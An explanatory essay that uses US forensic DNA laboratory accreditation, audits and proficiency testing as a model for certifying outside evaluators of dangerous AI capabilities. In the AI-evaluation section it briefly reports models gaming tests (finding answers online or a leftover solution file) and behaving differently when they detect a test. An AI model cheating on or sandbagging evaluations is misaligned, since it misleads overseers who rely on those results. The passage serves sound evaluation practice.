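# DNA laboratory accreditation and proficiency testing as a model for certifying AI evaluation labs

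## DNA databases, DNA laboratories and dangerous-capability evaluations

In the United States, a crime laboratory may add DNA profiles to the national DNA database only if it is accredited, meaning that an outside body has formally found it competent to do DNA testing. Outside inspectors must also audit the laboratory regularly, and its analysts must take proficiency tests on samples whose correct answers the organiser knows or later establishes. These requirements grew out of a 1994 federal statute. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which runs the database, sets out the details in its Quality Assurance Standards. The latest revision took effect on July 1, 2025.

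AI testing is much newer than DNA testing. Developers of powerful AI models let outside organisations test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or cause other severe harm. Companies and governments use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and several US laws and bills now provide for official approval of the testing organisations. The DNA scheme's suitability as a template for that approval depends partly on how similar the two kinds of testing are.

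### From a crime-scene sample to a DNA profile

Suppose a burglar cuts a hand on a broken window and the police swab the blood. The swab reaches the laboratory with a chain-of-custody record, which lists everyone who has held it. An analyst extracts the DNA by adding chemicals that break open the cells. Stray DNA can contaminate the batch during extraction, so the analyst also processes a "reagent blank", a tube with the same chemicals but no sample. DNA in the blank means the batch is contaminated. In its guidance to the current standards, the FBI (2025) requires at least one blank for every batch.

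The analyst usually measures how much human DNA the extract contains and then copies selected stretches of it by polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025), the edition for laboratories that process samples from known people, describes PCR as a repeating cycle in which the two strands of the DNA separate, short primers attach at chosen places, and an enzyme builds new strands from there. Each cycle can roughly double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Stray DNA multiplies just as fast, so the analyst runs two further controls through the copying step, one with known DNA, which should give a known profile, and one with no DNA, which should give nothing.

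The copied stretches are short tandem repeats, places where a brief sequence of DNA letters occurs several times in a row. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one version from each parent, so each site gives a pair of numbers, such as 14 and 17. An instrument sorts the copied fragments by length and displays them as peaks on a chart, and the analyst finds the number of repeats by comparing the peaks with those of fragments of known length. The FBI's core set has contained 20 sites since January 2017, up from 13, so a full profile has about 40 numbers.

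Reading the peaks takes judgement. A low peak may be background noise, and when a sample contains very little DNA, one of a person's two versions may not appear. A laboratory that reads peaks as simply present or absent must set one threshold for telling signal from noise and another below which it allows for a missing version, and must support both with its own experiments. Mixtures are harder to read. If two people bled on the glass, the analyst has to work out how many people contributed and, where possible, which numbers belong together. The FBI recommends that analysts interpret the evidence, as far as they can, before they see a suspect's profile, because knowing the suspect's numbers could influence how they read a doubtful peak.

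A second qualified person must then check the notes, the data and the conclusion. Before a crime-scene profile goes to the state database, two qualified people must read its numbers and agree on them. FBI-approved software may replace both readings if the DNA comes from a single person.

### CODIS and what a database hit means

The profile now enters the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS), the FBI programme and software that laboratories use to store and compare DNA profiles. CODIS has three levels. Laboratories keep local databases, each state has a database of profiles from its local laboratories, and the National DNA Index System (NDIS) is the national database. A profile moves up only if it meets the next level's rules. For example, local law may allow a laboratory to keep a victim's profile that the FBI would not accept into NDIS.

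In our burglary, the software might match the profile from the window to one taken from a convicted person in another state. Laboratories call this a "hit", according to the Global Forensic and Justice Center's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS)*. NDIS contains no names, so the laboratory that uploaded the crime-scene profile contacts the one that holds the offender's record, and the two confirm the match before investigators receive an identity. Even then, the police have only what North Carolina State Crime Lab's *Forensic Update* (2025) calls a possible investigative lead, since the person may have had an innocent reason to touch the window.

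In December 2000, NDIS held 441,181 offender profiles and 21,625 crime-scene profiles, according to FBI figures collected by Pryor, Ranka and colleagues (2025) in *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025*. It now holds over 26.5 million offender profiles and over 1.48 million crime-scene profiles from more than 200 laboratories, according to ISHI's *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026*, the outline of a forensic DNA conference talk by Lisa Grossweiler, the FBI's custodian of NDIS. She credits CODIS with aiding over 776,000 investigations. The FBI also uses "offender" for people who have been arrested but not convicted. Much of the recent growth comes from immigration detention. NDIS held more than 3.34 million detainee profiles by December 2025, up from just over 23,000 in 2016, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI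 DNA database*.

In a database this large, an incomplete profile can match many people by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten shares the same pair of numbers at any given site, and that the sites vary independently. A profile covering only six sites would match one stranger in a million, or about 26 people in a database of 26.5 million. A profile covering all 20 would match one in 10²⁰. A false match between two full profiles from unrelated people is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Contamination, swapped tubes and misread mixtures are more plausible causes, and testing more sites would not correct a tube swap.

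A false match can lead to the search, arrest or trial of an innocent person while the real offender escapes attention. The same kinds of mistake can also hide a true match, which leaves the public at risk for as long as the match goes undetected. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of Compliance with Standards Governing Combined DNA Index System Activities* (2018) illustrates the danger of delay. The auditors expected laboratories to notify investigators within two weeks of confirming a match, because a suspect still at large might commit further and worse crimes. At the state laboratory in Montgomery, Alabama, notification took between 3 and 147 business days across 40 matches, with an average of 30.

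Missed matches are also harder to find than false ones, because nobody has a particular reason to reopen a file when the software returns nothing. A false match gives two laboratories, and perhaps later a defence lawyer, a result to examine.

### From a threat to a capability score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests themselves and also bring in AI evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer. Four of these evaluators come up repeatedly below. METR is a US nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, concentrates on whether models deceive or work against the people who use and oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for chemical, biological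 and cyber misuse, among other risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does comparable work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.

The burglary has a rough counterpart in a cyber evaluation. The work begins with a threat, here an attacker with little training who uses a model to break into a power company's computers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, calls this stage risk modelling. Staff trace the path from a capability, such as finding flaws in software, to the harm it could enable. Ideally they also set a threshold in advance, meaning a level of capability that would call for action by the developer or the government.

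Evaluators then need a task, and since they can't let a model attack a real power company, they build a stand-in. One common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The stand-in may represent the real target poorly. The institute found that performance can differ greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

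The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails when given a plain instruction may succeed with a better prompt, software tools or extra training on similar problems. Evaluators may also have to get around safeguards that make the model refuse. They will understate the capability if they stop too early, but they can also inflate the score by tuning their prompts on the same questions they later report results for. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union cover this problem in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and holding back 20–30% for the final score.

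In a capture-the-flag task, the model either finds the hidden text or does not, and its chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The larger figure matters more to an attacker who can easily retry. For open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second AI model do the grading from a marking scheme, and they need to compare a sample of its marks with those of human experts.

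Someone also has to read the logs, because models sometimes score well by cheating, for instance by searching for the answer online or finding a solution file that a tester accidentally left in the test environment. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The final report should give the score along with the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the statistical uncertainty. It should also relate the score to the original threat, perhaps by comparing it with the scores of human experts or earlier models. This last step is the least settled, and the network excluded the interpretation of results from its guide.

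The UK AI Security Institute has described three tiers of testing, ranging from a few days of automated checks to several weeks of work with outside experts and human volunteers. Evaluators do not always get several weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

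Haste and limited access make false negatives more likely, meaning that evaluators miss a dangerous capability the model has. The developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and officials who trusted the result will not be watching for problems. A false positive, which overestimates what the model can do, may lead the developer to delay or restrict a useful product and spend money guarding against a danger that doesn't exist. Repeated false alarms could also teach people to ignore later warnings. As with DNA testing, a false negative is harder to notice than a false positive, because a low capability score gives people little reason to look again. It can also affect more people than a DNA error, since a misread blood sample usually affects one investigation but a released model's capabilities are available to every user.

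### Validity, competence and correctness

The recipient of a DNA report or an AI evaluation can doubt it on three grounds. The method may be unreliable, the organisation may not be able to use it properly, or this particular result may be wrong even though the method is sound and the organisation is competent. Each doubt calls for different evidence, so it helps to keep them apart.

Evidence about the method comes from validation experiments, which test whether it gives reliable answers and within what limits. The FBI distinguishes developmental validation, which establishes the conditions and limits of a new DNA method, from internal validation, which shows that an established method performs as expected in a particular laboratory. For the cyber evaluation, the corresponding evidence would show that models that do better at capture-the-flag tasks are also better able to help with real attacks.

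Accreditation mainly assesses the organisation. It covers a defined list of tests, called the scope of accreditation, so being accredited to profile blood does not show competence in fingerprints. An audit is an on-site inspection against written standards, and an external audit is done by people from outside the laboratory. Auditors and accreditors check validation records, but they do not re-examine whether PCR works. Proficiency tests, which the FBI requires DNA analysts to take twice a year, add direct evidence of performance, because an analyst who gets the right profile from a test sample has shown an ability to do the work. An AI evaluator would have to show, among other things, that its staff can draw out a capability that a model is known to have.

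None of this establishes that the profile from the broken window is right, because a competent analyst can still swap two tubes. To check the profile, the court or the police have to rely on the blank and the other controls in that batch, the second reader, and a repeat test if any of the swab is left. Similarly, the company that hosts an AI model may configure it incorrectly, so that a skilled evaluation team using a good test measures a weakened version without realising it. Logs and repeat runs can help expose this fault, which the evaluator's certificate cannot reveal.

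The AI Security Institute wrote in the same early account that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Approving an evaluator is a more modest step because it requires no verdict on any model, but an accreditor must still judge whether the organisation is competent at a specific task. Crime laboratories could offer a method that scientists had already validated. Where AI evaluators have no such method, an approval could still confirm that they keep good records and follow their own procedures, but it would give much less reason to believe their conclusions about what a model can do.

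## How US law made laboratory quality a condition of database access

When DNA evidence first reached American courts in the late 1980s, no regulator oversaw the laboratories that produced it. Private companies brought the technology to the police, each with its own method, while the FBI was developing another. Laboratories used different rules for declaring a match and reported their results differently, according to *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), a National Research Council committee's review of the field.

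Practitioners wrote the nearest thing to common rules. In November 1988 the FBI hosted 31 scientists from 16 laboratories in the United States and Canada, who formed a technical working group on DNA methods and published quality guidelines the next year. The group is now called the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM). According to its own history, courts came to treat the guidelines as minimum requirements. However, no statute required laboratories to follow them.

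### People v. Castro and the limits of court review

In February 1987, Vilma Ponce, who was seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter were stabbed to death in the Bronx. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on the watch of a suspect, Joseph Castro, who said it was his own. Lifecodes, a private company, reported that the DNA matched Ponce's. Its scientists put the odds against a coincidental match at 100 million to one, according to The Scientist's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

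In *People v. Castro* (1989), Judge Gerald Sheindlin heard ten expert witnesses over twelve weeks before deciding whether a jury could see the DNA evidence. He asked whether scientists accepted the theory of DNA identification and the techniques for applying it, and whether the laboratory, Lifecodes, had carried out those techniques properly on the samples in the case. He found that scientists accepted the theory and the techniques, but that Lifecodes had failed in several major respects.

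DNA tests at the time showed fragments as bands on X-ray film. In one test, Ponce's sample produced three bands and the blood from the watch produced five. If the two extra bands were human DNA, the blood came from somebody else. Bacterial contamination was another possible explanation, but Lifecodes had tested for bacterial DNA and found none at those positions. It had not run further experiments that might have settled the question, and by the time of the hearing it was too late to run them. Lifecodes had also tried to determine the sex of the person whose blood was on the watch without running both a male and a female control. Its estimate of the profile's rarity was also unsound, because it had used one rule to declare the match and another to calculate how common the profile was.

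Sheindlin excluded the evidence of a match, and the prosecution conceded the point. He would have let a jury hear that the blood was not Castro's, since all the experts agreed on that. No jury heard the case because Castro pleaded guilty in 1989, according to the Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017). Lifecodes may have been right about whose blood it was, but it had not done the work needed to show it. In *People v Keene*, another New York case, the trial court also found that Lifecodes "did not substantially perform scientifically accepted tests".

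Castro showed that a court could catch poor laboratory work, but only after the work was done and at great expense. The defence needed its own geneticists. Sheindlin knew of no earlier case in which a judge had excluded DNA evidence as unproven science, and some other judges let the jury weigh the quality of the laboratory's work.

### The 1992 case for compulsory accreditation

The National Research Council committee wanted laboratories checked before a case reached court, because it expected errors to come mainly from poor laboratory work rather than chance matches. A voluntary accreditation programme had existed since 1985 and covered some 77 crime laboratories in the United States and Australia. However, it published no list of laboratories that had failed, and laboratories could supply evidence for trials without taking part.

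The committee considered certifying individual analysts, but thought this inadequate because an analyst's results depend on the laboratory's procedures, chemicals and management. It also doubted that grants tied to standards would be enough, partly because private laboratories might not want the money. It recommended that courts treat a lack of accreditation as initial evidence of substandard work, and that Congress require every forensic laboratory that does DNA typing to be accredited.

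The Department of Health and Human Services already regulated medical laboratories, so the committee wanted it to oversee the scheme and hire an outside organisation to run it. The committee thought the Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, lacked the expertise and might look like an advocate for the technology. It also thought the FBI was unsuitable as the accreditor because the FBI ran a forensic laboratory itself.

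### The statute from 1994 to 2017

The DNA Identification Act of September 1994 authorised the FBI Director to set up a national database and gave the Director, rather than the health department, the job of issuing quality standards. Congress attached conditions to the profiles in the database, but the Act did not require accreditation. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Crime Control and Law Enforcement* title show how the conditions have changed.

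Under the 1994 wording, a profile had to come from work done for a criminal justice agency under public standards at least as strict as the FBI's. The laboratory and its analysts had to take external proficiency tests at least every 180 days. The law also limited who could see the data, and a laboratory that broke the quality or privacy rules could lose access. Congress separately called for blind tests, which are disguised as ordinary work, but did not make them a condition of access.

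The practitioners' guidelines served as interim standards until the FBI's own took effect, in October 1998 for laboratories handling crime-scene evidence and in April 1999 for those profiling convicted offenders. Accreditation was not yet required, but in the preface to the FBI's *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Laboratories* (1998), the board that drafted them urged laboratories to seek it "with all deliberate speed". The board saw that written standards would achieve little unless somebody checked compliance.

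In December 2000 Congress replaced the 180-day limit between tests with the word "semiannual". This loosened the rule slightly, since two tests in a year can fall more than 180 days apart.

The larger change came in October 2004, when the Justice for All Act replaced the testing clause for contributing laboratories with two other conditions. Within two years, each laboratory had to obtain accreditation from a nonprofit professional association of people working in forensic science. It also had to undergo an external audit at least every two years to show that it met the FBI's standards. The present combination of accreditation and proficiency testing therefore grew in stages, with Congress requiring testing first and adding accreditation and audits ten years later.

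Contributing laboratories still have to test their analysts, but the duty now comes from the FBI's standards. The U.S. Code requires the FBI Director to include proficiency testing in those standards, along with a system for grading the results. The current standards call for external tests twice a year, and a laboratory must show its auditors that it complies. The Director could change that interval without an act of Congress, except for the FBI's own DNA staff, because a separate section of the statute still requires them to take external tests twice a year.

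In August 2017 Congress opened a second route into the database by allowing police and other criminal justice agencies to contribute profiles from Rapid DNA instruments, which turn a sample into a profile automatically. The FBI must approve the instrument and the agency must follow the FBI's procedures, which took effect for police booking stations in September 2020, according to FBI slides published by ISHI (2021). An agency using this route does not need the accreditation or the audits every two years that the statute requires of laboratories. Much of the assurance about the quality of these profiles therefore has to come from the FBI's approval of the instrument.

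### Who sets the rules and who applies them

Several bodies share the work, and the FBI is involved in nearly all of it. The table draws on the statute, SWGDAM's 2022 bylaws, and the FBI's *National DNA Index System (NDIS) Operational Procedures Manual* (2019).

| Task | Who does it | The FBI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend standards | DNA Advisory Board from 1995 to 2000, then SWGDAM | The Director appointed the board from outside nominations and now appoints SWGDAM's chair |
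| Issue standards | FBI Director | Final decision |
| Accredit laboratories | Private nonprofit bodies (ANAB and A2LA in 2019) | The NDIS Procedures Board, chaired by an FBI official, approves the accreditors |
| Review audits that found problems | NDIS Audit Review Panel | The FBI names the chair and supplies at least two other members; at least two come from state or local laboratories |
| Suspend laboratories | NDIS Custodian | The custodian is an FBI official |
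| Hear appeals | NDIS Procedures Board or a senior official of the FBI Laboratory, depending on the decision | The FBI has three votes on the board, alongside eight state and local members |

A laboratory arranges its own external audit and must send the report to the FBI within 30 days of receiving it, along with its plan for fixing any problems. The laboratory can still pass if the panel accepts the corrections. If the panel finds that a breach remains, the case goes to the Procedures Board, and the laboratory's director has two weeks to respond and may then explain the laboratory's position to the board. A further appeal goes to the deputy assistant director of the FBI Laboratory, whose decision is final.

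The custodian can also suspend a laboratory without waiting for this process. Grounds include losing accreditation, missing an external audit and having fewer than two full-time qualified analysts. The laboratory has two weeks to appeal to the Procedures Board, where the custodian cannot vote on the case.

### Why losing access is a strong sanction

A suspended laboratory can't upload the profiles it produces during the suspension, and it may not be able to upload them afterwards. The custodian can order it to remove older profiles if the audit gives reason to doubt them. Before readmitting the laboratory, the FBI may require another external audit or a review of the profiles by an analyst from a different laboratory.

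Losing access is a strong sanction because there is no other national database. If a burglar whose blood is found at a scene has a record only in another state, a search of local and state profiles will find nothing. Police can't solve this by paying a private company alone, because only public laboratories can submit profiles. The company's results have to go through a participating public laboratory that takes responsibility for them.

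The threat of exclusion from the national database grew stronger as more states joined. James (2012) notes in *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* that only nine states took part when the database opened in 1998. A laboratory that stayed out then gave up relatively little. By the time James wrote, laboratories in all 50 states belonged, so an excluded laboratory lost the chance to find matches across the country.

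Federal funding gives laboratories another reason to keep their database access. James, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, calculated that Congress had appropriated about $785 million since fiscal year 2006 to reduce DNA backlogs and expand laboratories. Many of the programmes this money supports pay laboratories to analyse waiting samples and enter the profiles in the national database. A laboratory that has lost access can't finish that work, which weakens its claim to the money.

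The sanction can also apply to individual analysts. According to James, those who fail their semiannual tests may not enter profiles in CODIS, though their colleagues still can.

However, suspending a laboratory hurts police, who lose leads, and victims, who wait longer for an answer. This gives the FBI a reason to prefer correcting a laboratory's problems to suspending it, especially when it serves a whole state. The law is also narrower than the 1992 committee wanted. The committee would have barred a failing laboratory from DNA typing until it complied, whereas the federal statute only keeps its profiles out of the database. Unless a court or state law intervenes, the laboratory can continue to produce evidence for trials.

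Crime laboratories take accreditation seriously partly because they need access to the national DNA database, which only the FBI can grant. Official approval of an AI evaluator would matter as much only if something comparably valuable depended on it, such as access to unreleased models or permission for a developer to sell its model.

### The FBI as standard-setter and participant

The FBI's own laboratory does DNA testing under standards that the FBI issues and enforces. This is close to the arrangement the National Research Council committee advised against, and the objection still has merit. An agency that wants a large and productive database has some reason to be lenient with the laboratories that supply its profiles, and its officials may find it awkward to strictly enforce a rule that their own laboratory struggles to meet.

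There were still practical reasons for choosing the FBI. By 1992 it had trained more than 200 scientists from 74 laboratories, and its method was the most widely used in public laboratories. The operator of a shared database also has a strong interest in consistency, because a search works only if different laboratories get nearly identical results from the same sample. The FBI would therefore have good reason to push for common methods and controls, but less reason to publicise laboratories' mistakes.

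The change of advisers after 2000 made the double role more concerning. By law, the DNA Advisory Board had to include geneticists with no ties to a forensic laboratory and a member from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. SWGDAM has no equivalent rule. Its voting members hold technical posts in laboratories that contribute to the database or in other federal DNA laboratories, while academics attend as invited guests and cannot vote on the final text. The people who draft the standards therefore work mostly for the laboratories that must follow them. This keeps the rules workable, but it also means a costly new requirement needs the support of people whose laboratories would pay for it.

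Some safeguards limit the FBI's influence. It may have no more than five regular members in SWGDAM at a time, and state and local members outnumber its representatives on the Procedures Board. SWGDAM must open proposed changes to public comment for at least 30 days, although it publishes neither the comments nor its responses. The Justice Department's Inspector General separately audits laboratories and checks whether their profiles belong in the database. These safeguards give no one outside the Justice Department a veto, since the statute requires the Director only to consider the advisers' recommendations before issuing the standards.

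## What accreditors and auditors check in a DNA laboratory

A laboratory that contributes to the national DNA database has to meet both ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of every kind, and the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards, which cover only DNA work.

### Two layers of standards

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to act impartially, employ competent staff, choose suitable methods, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, keep adequate records and correct its mistakes. Because the standard applies to every kind of test, it leaves the technical detail to each field. For example, a laboratory must validate a method it develops itself, but the standard does not specify which DNA samples to run. Accrediting bodies such as ANAB and A2LA send assessors to check whether a laboratory meets the standard.

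ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* for the Center for Human Identification in Fort Worth, Texas, lists three layers of requirements: ISO/IEC 17025, the FBI's standards, and a set of general requirements for forensic laboratories. The centre has been accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 since December 2010, and its current certificate expires in January 2027. OSBI's *CODIS Unit Policy Manual* (2025), which governs database work at Oklahoma's state crime laboratory, refers staff to the same three sources.

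The FBI's standards are much more specific than the international standard, which requires competent staff but doesn't specify university coursework or a minimum number of analysts, as the FBI's rules do. Forensic scientists audit laboratories against the FBI's standards. Each auditor must have completed the FBI's DNA auditor course, and at least one member of the team must be, or have been, a qualified analyst in the technologies the laboratory uses. The approved accreditors also audit against the FBI's standards, so one inspection can cover both sets of requirements.

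A laboratory may set itself stricter rules than the FBI's. If it breaks one of them, auditors must record a finding, even if the laboratory still meets the FBI's minimum. This discourages laboratories from advertising standards they don't follow, but it also gives cautious managers a reason to set less strict rules.

The current edition of the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards (QAS) was published on January 27, 2025, about five months before it took effect. According to ISHI's workshop outline, *2025 FBI QAS*, the new edition changed the rules on personnel, validation and audits, and allowed for software that reads crime-scene profiles without human help. It also added two standards for Rapid DNA instruments. Forensic Magazine's *Rapid DNA Evidence Coming to CODIS* reports that laboratories can now search CODIS with crime-scene profiles from these instruments. At least seven states had already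 been running such searches in their own separate databases.

### The technical leader and the analysts

Every DNA laboratory needs a technical leader, a full-time employee who is responsible for its scientific work. The technical leader must have experience as a qualified analyst and relevant university training, including at least one graduate-level course, and must complete the FBI's auditor course within a year of appointment. The job includes approving new methods and plans to correct errors, and checking that staff are qualified.

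The technical leader has the authority to stop testing. A laboratory director or quality manager may have it too, but the FBI requires the technical leader's authorisation before testing resumes, so a director who is worried about a backlog can't restart a faulty process alone. If the technical leader's post falls vacant and nobody else is qualified to fill it, the laboratory may finish the cases it has begun but can't start new ones until the FBI approves its plan for covering the gap.

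A laboratory must also have at least two full-time employees who are qualified analysts, not counting contractors. This makes it more likely that somebody on the staff can check each analyst's work. The FBI had heard complaints about laboratories with a single analyst long before the present edition. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Combined DNA Index System Operational and Laboratory Vulnerabilities* (2006) reports a survey of the administrators who run CODIS in each laboratory. Of the 144 who replied, eight percent knew of a laboratory with what they considered a serious weakness. Their examples included one-person laboratories, technical leaders who worked elsewhere and took little part, and profiles that went into the database before anyone had fully reviewed them.

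In its reply to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI agreed to pass these complaints to SWGDAM for its review of the standards. The current rules address all three. They require two analysts, visits to each laboratory at least twice a year by a technical leader who works remotely, and a documented review before a profile reaches the state database.

New analysts must complete the laboratory's training programme and pass a competency test before they work on cases. They need further training whenever they take on a new technology, testing kit or type of interpretation software. Once qualified, they take the twice-yearly proficiency tests and complete at least eight hours of continuing education a year. They must also read scientific papers, which does not count towards the eight hours. Analysts who testify in court must have their testimony monitored at least once a year.

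The laboratory's CODIS administrator controls its use of the database and can cut off an analyst, or the whole laboratory, if the data look unreliable. Others may also be able to do this, but only the administrator can authorise the analyst or laboratory to resume.

### Validation before use

A laboratory may not use a method on real samples until both developmental and internal validation are complete. Developmental validation applies to a new technology, testing kit or type of instrument. It has to establish what the method detects, how people inherit the stretches of DNA it targets, and how common each version is in the relevant populations. Other experiments find the smallest and largest amounts of DNA that give a usable result and check whether animal or bacterial DNA can produce a signal. Crime-scene samples are often dirty, so developers may add substances that interfere with DNA copying,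 such as humic acid, which occurs in soil. They also test mixtures and repeat measurements to see whether the results agree.

The manufacturer or another laboratory can do this work. A laboratory that relies on it must have the underlying studies available, but they need not be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The FBI encourages publication but also accepts conference presentations and summaries by other forensic laboratories.

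For internal validation, the laboratory's analysts test samples with known profiles and mock evidence typical of its casework, and compare the results with the previous method's where they can. They also measure how often stray DNA appears in the laboratory's rooms and chemicals. In one common experiment, they gradually dilute a known person's DNA until one of the person's two versions of the DNA at a site begins to disappear from the results. This helps the laboratory set the threshold below which analysts must allow for a missing version.

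The FBI sets no fixed number of samples for these studies. The technical leader must judge how many are needed to support the method's reliability and reveal its limits. Laboratories in the same state system may share some of the work, but each site must do its own studies of precision, sensitivity and contamination. A laboratory that moves to a new building must repeat these three studies, even if it brings the same staff and machines.

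The amount of new work depends on what the laboratory changes:

- If it buys a different model of the machine that heats and cools samples during PCR, it compares the old and new machines on similar samples. Poor agreement may call for further validation.
- If it then changes the temperature or length of the cycles, it must carry out new internal validation, because the change could affect sensitivity and the rules for interpreting results.
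- If it introduces a robot that also needs new chemicals and different steps, it has to treat the process as a new method.

Similar rules apply to software that interprets DNA data. A new algorithm or statistical formula is a major revision, which requires validation. The laboratory must also check that functions the developer did not mean to change still work, for example by running old data through the new version and comparing the results. A cosmetic change needs only a basic check that the program works.

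### Evidence, equipment and review

Auditors also trace each sample through the laboratory. Each item needs a unique identifier, secure storage and a record of every transfer. Seals must visibly show if anyone has opened them. The laboratory has to decide in writing whether the liquid DNA extract counts as evidence, because this determines whether it must also record who handles the extract.

Written procedures must specify the chemicals, equipment, sample preparation and controls for each step. Before using a new batch of an important chemical on evidence, staff test it on known samples, since a failed reaction could use up an irreplaceable bloodstain. They also check the instruments that directly affect results, such as the thermometers used to confirm a machine's temperature. To check a whole typing method, the laboratory runs DNA with a documented profile, either a certified reference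 material, available from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a local sample traceable to one.

The person who reviews an analyst's conclusions must be qualified in the same method and software and can't be the author of the report. The laboratory needs a written procedure for disagreements the two can't resolve. It must also review a selection of case files once a year. The technical leader chooses the files and may focus on a known weakness, such as complex mixtures.

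When something goes wrong in a case, a proficiency test, court testimony or an audit, the laboratory must decide how serious it is. A minor error may need only a documented correction. For a more serious problem, staff write a corrective action plan that identifies the cause where possible, sets deadlines for corrections and includes steps to prevent a repeat. They should also consider whether earlier results are still usable.

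### The audit cycle

A laboratory must undergo an audit every calendar year, with 6 to 18 months between audits. Its own staff may carry out the audit in some years, but auditors from another organisation must do so at least every second year. The laboratory must ensure that the external team is qualified, and the auditors confirm their qualifications in writing before they begin.

The audit team checks the laboratory's records against a checklist based on the FBI's standards. Most of the review goes back at least to the previous annual audit. For staff qualifications, training and validation, an external team goes back at least to the previous external audit.

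Once external auditors have approved a person's qualifications or a validation study, later teams don't have to examine them again, although they may. This saves a lot of time in a laboratory with many long-serving analysts. But a weak study that one team approves may not be examined again for as long as the laboratory uses the method.

If the laboratory fails to meet a requirement, the auditors write a finding that identifies the relevant standard. They should deliver their report within 30 days of the audit, and the laboratory can ask the FBI for more time to respond. If there are no findings, the chair of the FBI's Audit Review Panel can close the audit without the rest of the panel.

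The panel took an average of 232 days to close an audit in 2003 and 91 days in 2004, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Audits in which the laboratory disputed a finding took an average of 47 days longer than straightforward ones.

A laboratory that repairs a breach normally keeps its access to the database, but it must report some problems without waiting for the next audit. It must tell the FBI within five business days if it loses its accreditation, its ability to do DNA testing or its second full-time analyst, or if it loses its technical leader and has no qualified replacement. State officials can also request that a laboratory's access be suspended, and a laboratory that discovers a serious problem can request its own suspension.

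### A finding from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory uses software to interpret DNA mixtures, and its internal validation covered mixtures from two and three people. An external auditor reading case files finds a report on a mixture from four people. The report's conclusion may be correct, but the laboratory has no evidence that it can use the software reliably on four-person mixtures.

The auditor writes a finding under the standard that requires validation data to cover the mixtures a laboratory expects in its casework. The FBI forbids the auditor from recommending a remedy in the audit document, and the laboratory is responsible for choosing one.

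If the laboratory has a study of four-person mixtures that the auditor overlooked, it can contest the finding and send the study to the FBI, but it must say clearly that it disagrees. According to the FBI's procedures manual, if a laboratory submits a correction for a finding it disputes, the audit may be closed without a ruling on whether the finding was justified.

In this case there is no such study. The technical leader stops work on four-person mixtures, and staff find six earlier reports in the files. They trace the error to the written procedure, which never stated a maximum number of people, so neither the analysts nor the reviewers had a limit to apply. The laboratory must now either restrict the software to mixtures of up to three people or validate it for four.

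The laboratory chooses to validate, so staff prepare mixtures from four known people, varying the total amount of DNA and each person's share. They then compare the mixtures with the profiles of the four contributors and many non-contributors. If the software performs well except when one person's share is very small, the new procedure must exclude such mixtures. Staff reassess the six old cases against the new limits. If any of the six profiles is in CODIS, the laboratory must also inform its CODIS administrator, who can have an unreliable profile removed.

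The laboratory sends the FBI its corrective action plan, which the technical leader has approved, along with the revised procedure. If the work is still under way, the panel can accept the plan provisionally and wait for confirmation that the laboratory has carried it out. The FBI can also require the next annual audit to be external. The auditors at that visit must check that the laboratory has responded to the finding, and if they see another four-person case outside the new limits, they can report it again.

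### What the Inspector General found

In a 2001 review, the Justice Department's Inspector General tested 1,308 DNA profiles at eight laboratories and found that 55 of them, or about 4%, were incomplete or did not belong in the database. Six of the eight laboratories had submitted at least one of these 55 profiles.

The FBI responded by requiring every CODIS user to sign an annual form confirming that they understood which profiles the database accepts. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General then reviewed 18 laboratory audits completed in fiscal years 2004 and 2005. Staff at six of the laboratories had not completed the forms, and 11 laboratories had improperly uploaded crime-scene profiles. Four had uploaded a profile that matched the victim, and two had uploaded one from another known person who was not a suspect. At three laboratories, the case files were so disorganized that the auditors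 could not verify some of the profiles.

Overall, the office counted 17 recurring breaches of the database rules, 13 problems with uploaded profiles and only four breaches of the quality standards. The difference may be partly because the scientists who carried out the regular external audits did not check whether profiles were eligible for the national database. Mistakes about eligibility could therefore persist in a laboratory that had passed every audit. The FBI's CODIS staff have since begun assessing whether laboratories follow the database rules.

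The office also studied 41 external audits that DNA scientists had conducted and the FBI's panel had closed in 2004 and 2005. The audits contained 112 findings, and only six laboratories had none. The table lists some of the problems that auditors found at more than one laboratory.

| Problem | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Poorly calibrated thermometers for temperature checks | 6 |
| Missing records in case files | 6 |
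| No record of cleaning or decontamination | 6 |
| Incomplete records of evidence transfers | 5 |
| No documentation of which analysts could test bones or teeth | 4 |
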